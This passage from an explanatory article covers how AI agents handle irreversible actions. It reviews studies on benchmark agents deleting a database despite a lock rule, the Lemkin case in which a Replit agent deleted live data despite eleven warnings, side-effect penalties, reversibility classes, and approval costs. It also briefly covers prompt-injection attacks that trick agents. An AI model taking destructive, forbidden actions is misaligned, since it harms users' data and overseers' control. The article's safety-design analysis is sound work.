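The percentages are weak evidence of how often an agent would delete a database. When Zhang reworded the lock rule without changing its meaning, Sonnet's rate rose from 56% to 77%. The rule is also unfamiliar, whereas a model's training data probably includes many warnings about deleting files. On the other hand, Zhang's agents had the rule in their instructions, and real software often gives no such warning. Some ordinary reading does have consequences. Opening a message may send a read receipt, a laboratory test may use up the only sample, and a download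 link may work only once.

The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that a model can know an action's consequences and still not consider them before acting. Zhang therefore suggests that a warning might work better in each tool's description than in the agent's general instructions. Zhang has not tested this, and cites another benchmark in which hints about a function's effects made no measurable difference. Lemkin's eleven warnings were general instructions, but we can't tell from one case whether their placement was the problem.

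### How much of a plan to fix in advance

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that have to act before they know their surroundings. In the main task, the agent has to reach a coin in a nine-room building, knowing which room holds the coin but not how the rooms connect. A conservative agent plans only through connections it has seen, so it typically enters an unexplored room and then replans. An aggressive agent guesses the missing connections, plans the whole route, and replans when a move fails. Some aggressive agents also received statistics about the layout, for example that one room lies west of another 83% of the time.

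Huang and colleagues measured the share of problems solved, failed attempts, calls to the model and the amount of text it wrote. The aggressive and conservative agents solved similar shares of problems. In the coin task, the aggressive agents had far more failed attempts, but they made about 40% fewer calls when given the statistics. Without the statistics, they saved few calls. The conservative agents never received the statistics, so the 40% reduction reflects both planning further ahead and having better information.

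Some of the aggressive agents wrote a formal description of the building for a separate planning program and treated the likely connections almost as facts. A route that depends on three independent connections, each with an 83% chance of existing, works only 57% of the time. The statistics in this experiment were always accurate, and inaccurate ones would presumably have caused more failures.

The better approach depends on how much harm a failed move does. Suppose a conservative agent makes ten calls and has no failures, while an aggressive one makes six calls, five of which lead to a failed move. If each call carries a penalty of 1 and each failed move adds a penalty of c, the conservative agent's total is 10 and the aggressive agent's is 6 + 5c. The aggressive agent does better only if c is less than 0.8. In the coin task, a failed move does no damage because the agent stays where it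 was. If a failed action could ruin a laboratory sample, the extra calls would be worth making.

Huang and colleagues also tried agents that began aggressively and became conservative after a certain number of failures. For the agents that wrote their own plans, this reduced failures and needed nearly as few calls as the aggressive approach. But it would be a poor policy for irreversible actions, because the first failure might do the damage. An agent facing such actions should start conservatively and plan further ahead only once it knows its surroundings.

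Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of early settling inside the model. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer each of 100 questions ten times by searching for documents, and recorded its internal activations at the fourth step. The more similar the activations were across the ten runs, the less the runs tended to vary in length (correlation −0.35).

This measures how stable the agent's behaviour is, not whether it has settled too soon. Runs that found the same documents had similar activations and similar lengths, and the correlation nearly disappeared once Mehta and Datta accounted for the text the agent had read. Activations were also similar for questions the model usually got right and questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer. Telling the agent to commit to one strategy made its runs 28% less variable than giving it neutral text of the same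 length, but no more accurate. Compared with the ordinary agent, the reduction was 15%, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Neither study tested whether agents commit too early to irreversible actions, because the agents could go back to another room or run another search at any time. Their results concern what an agent loses by changing its plan, which is much easier to recover from than the loss of a live database.

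### Penalising lost possibilities

A designer can give an agent a reason to avoid irreversible actions by changing its objective. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when its actions make other states of the world harder to reach. If s is the state after the agent has acted and s′ is a baseline state for comparison, the penalty is

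d(s, s′) = (1/N) Σ max[R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0]

multiplied by a constant that sets how much the penalty matters. The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent could get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with each further step it would need, and is 0 if it can't get there at all. Taking the larger of the difference and 0 means that the agent pays for possibilities it removes but earns nothing for adding new ones.

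Suppose a computer holds two files, each either present or gone, so there are four possible states. There is no backup. For simplicity, R is 1 for any state the agent can still reach. The baseline is the state in which the agent does nothing.

| What the agent does | States it can still reach | Relative reachability penalty | Penalty if only a return to the baseline counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
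| Deletes one file | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Deletes both files | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The last column shows the weakness of a simpler penalty. Once the agent has deleted one file, it can't return to the baseline and has already incurred the whole penalty, so it has no reason to spare the other. With relative reachability, deleting the second file adds another 0.25 to the penalty. If the agent could restore deleted files from a recycle bin, neither measure would penalise deletion, though a version that counts steps would add a small penalty for the extra ones.

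The choice of baseline affects whether the agent incurs penalties for other people's actions. Suppose the baseline is the state at the start of the task, and a colleague deletes one of the files because it is obsolete. The agent incurs a penalty of 0.5 for the deletion, which it can avoid if it is able to lock the file first. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because the customer can't undo eating it.

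Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes this incentive but can create another. Suppose the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off the belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so after collecting the reward the agent may put it back on the belt to bring the world closer to that outcome. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step alone. Once the agent has saved the vase, the comparison starts from a world in which the vase is safe. They also compare how the two options would play out over time. Otherwise, an agent that scheduled a file to be deleted at midnight would incur no penalty at the time of scheduling, because the file would still exist.

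Their tests used small grid worlds, and the method is hard to apply to ordinary software. A folder of 100 files, each either present or gone, has more than 10³⁰ states. The formula also counts every state equally, so it penalises losing a temporary file as much as losing the only copy of a contract. Option value would give more weight to the contract because the agent is more likely to need it. A firm that rents a model from another company usually can't change the objective the model was trained on, but it can change the tools the model uses.

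### Sorting actions by how to undo them

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. An idempotent action, such as reading a file, leaves the world unchanged. A reversible action has an exact inverse, as when the agent creates a file that it can delete. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but the agent can make the result acceptable by giving something up, such as the fee for cancelling a booking. An irreversible action can be neither reversed nor compensated for. The name "idempotent" is slightly misleading, since it usually means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Switching on a light is idempotent in that sense, but it changes the room. Reading can also have consequences, as it does in Zhang's worlds.

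The classes matter when the user changes the instructions partway through a task. According to Zhai and colleagues' cost principle, an earlier action that conflicts with the new instructions has no cost if it is idempotent, and usually little if it is reversible. If it is compensable, some cost is unavoidable, and if it is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. This follows directly from the definitions, but it implies that even a cleverer agent can lower these costs only before it acts, by delaying the action or using tools that are easier to undo.

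Suppose a user asks for an indoor dinner, and the agent has taken four steps when the user decides on an outdoor barbecue instead.

| Step | Class | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for restaurants | Idempotent | 0 |
| 2. Create a guest list | Reversible | About 0 |
| 3. Book a restaurant | Compensable | Fee of 50 |
| 4. Book a photographer | Compensable | Fee of 100 |

Zhai and colleagues' rule is to find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, then undo it and everything after it. Here that action is step 3, so the agent keeps the search and the guest list, cancels both bookings at a cost of 150, and plans again. This is better than starting from scratch, but the photographer could work just as well outdoors, so the agent could cancel only the restaurant, at a cost of 50. Zhai and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal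 only among rules that undo every step after some point.

They tested it with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as planning an event, with 144 runs for each method in the table. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the change | Quality | Finished steps discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Undo from the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
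| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

The rule produced about the same quality as a full restart and discarded far less work, but it used 17% more tokens. The average of 0.78 discarded steps suggests that the conflicting action was usually the last one the agent had taken. If so, these tests rarely included a later booking that the agent could have kept, like the photographer in the example.

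The agent could have avoided both fees by leaving the bookings until the end, but waiting can also cost money. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user will change the plan. Booking the restaurant now would then cost 0.2 × 50 = 10 in expected fees. If waiting for the user to confirm carries a 10% chance of losing the table, and a replacement would cost 150 more, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × 150 = 15, so the agent should book now.

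Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published a more detailed specification in November 2026, with a suggested policy for each class.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, since the action changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the previous state exactly | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
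| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing can undo the action or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if somebody has saved the previous state, the agent can restore it without help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Sending a message to an outsider therefore belongs in R4, even if the agent can delete it afterwards. A tool the system doesn't recognise also belongs in R4 unless a trusted source has labelled it. The deletion of Lemkin's data would probably belong in R3, because a backup existed but a person had to restore it.

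Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether restoring the old state is enough. An agent edited a file, someone else then changed it, and the researchers put back the copy from before the agent's edit. In all eight tests with a later change, this erased the other person's work. Restoring the copy only if nobody had touched the file since protected that work but left the agent's mistake in place. Merging the versions solved the problem when the two edits were in different paragraphs, but not when they were on the same line. A Replit rollback carries a similar risk because it discards everything done since the chosen checkpoint.

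The class can also depend on details that aren't clear from the tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft in a plain text box, then reopened the tab. The draft returned in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari. In a more elaborate text editor, the draft was lost in all three.

### The price of caution

Waghmare and Sufi applied their system to recordings of agents at work and counted how often it would have asked for approval. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have made 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run. A simple rule that asked before every change would have made 1,895, so the system's more detailed classes did not reduce interruptions. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. Saving a copy before changing a file would have avoided only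 one request in the harmless runs, because few of the recorded actions were changes to private files that a saved copy could reverse.

The system did better against attacks in which planted text tricks an agent into following an outsider's instructions. It would have asked about the harmful action in all 29 cases that the researchers could trace, compared with 18 for the simple rule. It would have asked in the other 11 because it treated visiting a web page as a possible leak of private data, another case in which an action that looks like reading can have consequences.

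Errors in classification are hard to measure because there is no agreed set of correct answers. Waghmare and Sufi compared their labels with the hints that software makers supply for 481 tools, and 118 differed. If a firm used the hints to decide when to ask for approval, 20 tools would run without approval that the labels require, and 41 would need approval that the labels do not require. The labels may be wrong too. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with suggestions from an AI system, he agreed with 75, rated 67 as harder to undo than labelled and rated six as easier.

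These two kinds of error do very different amounts of harm. Suppose an approval takes a person three minutes and the agent makes a mistake in one action out of 100. If the person catches every mistake, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would take more than 300 minutes to repair. For a file that the agent can restore in a minute, asking wastes nearly three minutes each time. For a database that would take a month to rebuild, failing to ask loses far more time on average than many unnecessary requests. But if people get so many requests that they catch only half of the mistakes, the threshold doubles to 600 minutes. Asking about trivial actions can therefore weaken the protection against serious mistakes. Waiting for an answer may also do damage, as it could for the owner of the leaking fuel tank.

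Developers can sometimes avoid both the approvals and the classification. After the deletion, Replit began giving each app separate databases for testing and for live data, with the agent restricted to the test database by default. An agent that misreads an empty result can then delete only test data, whether or not it recognises the command as destructive. A person still has to decide when to apply a change to the live database, but can do so once, after seeing it work on the test data, instead of approving every command. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything, although SaaStr doubts that this will enforce a freeze.
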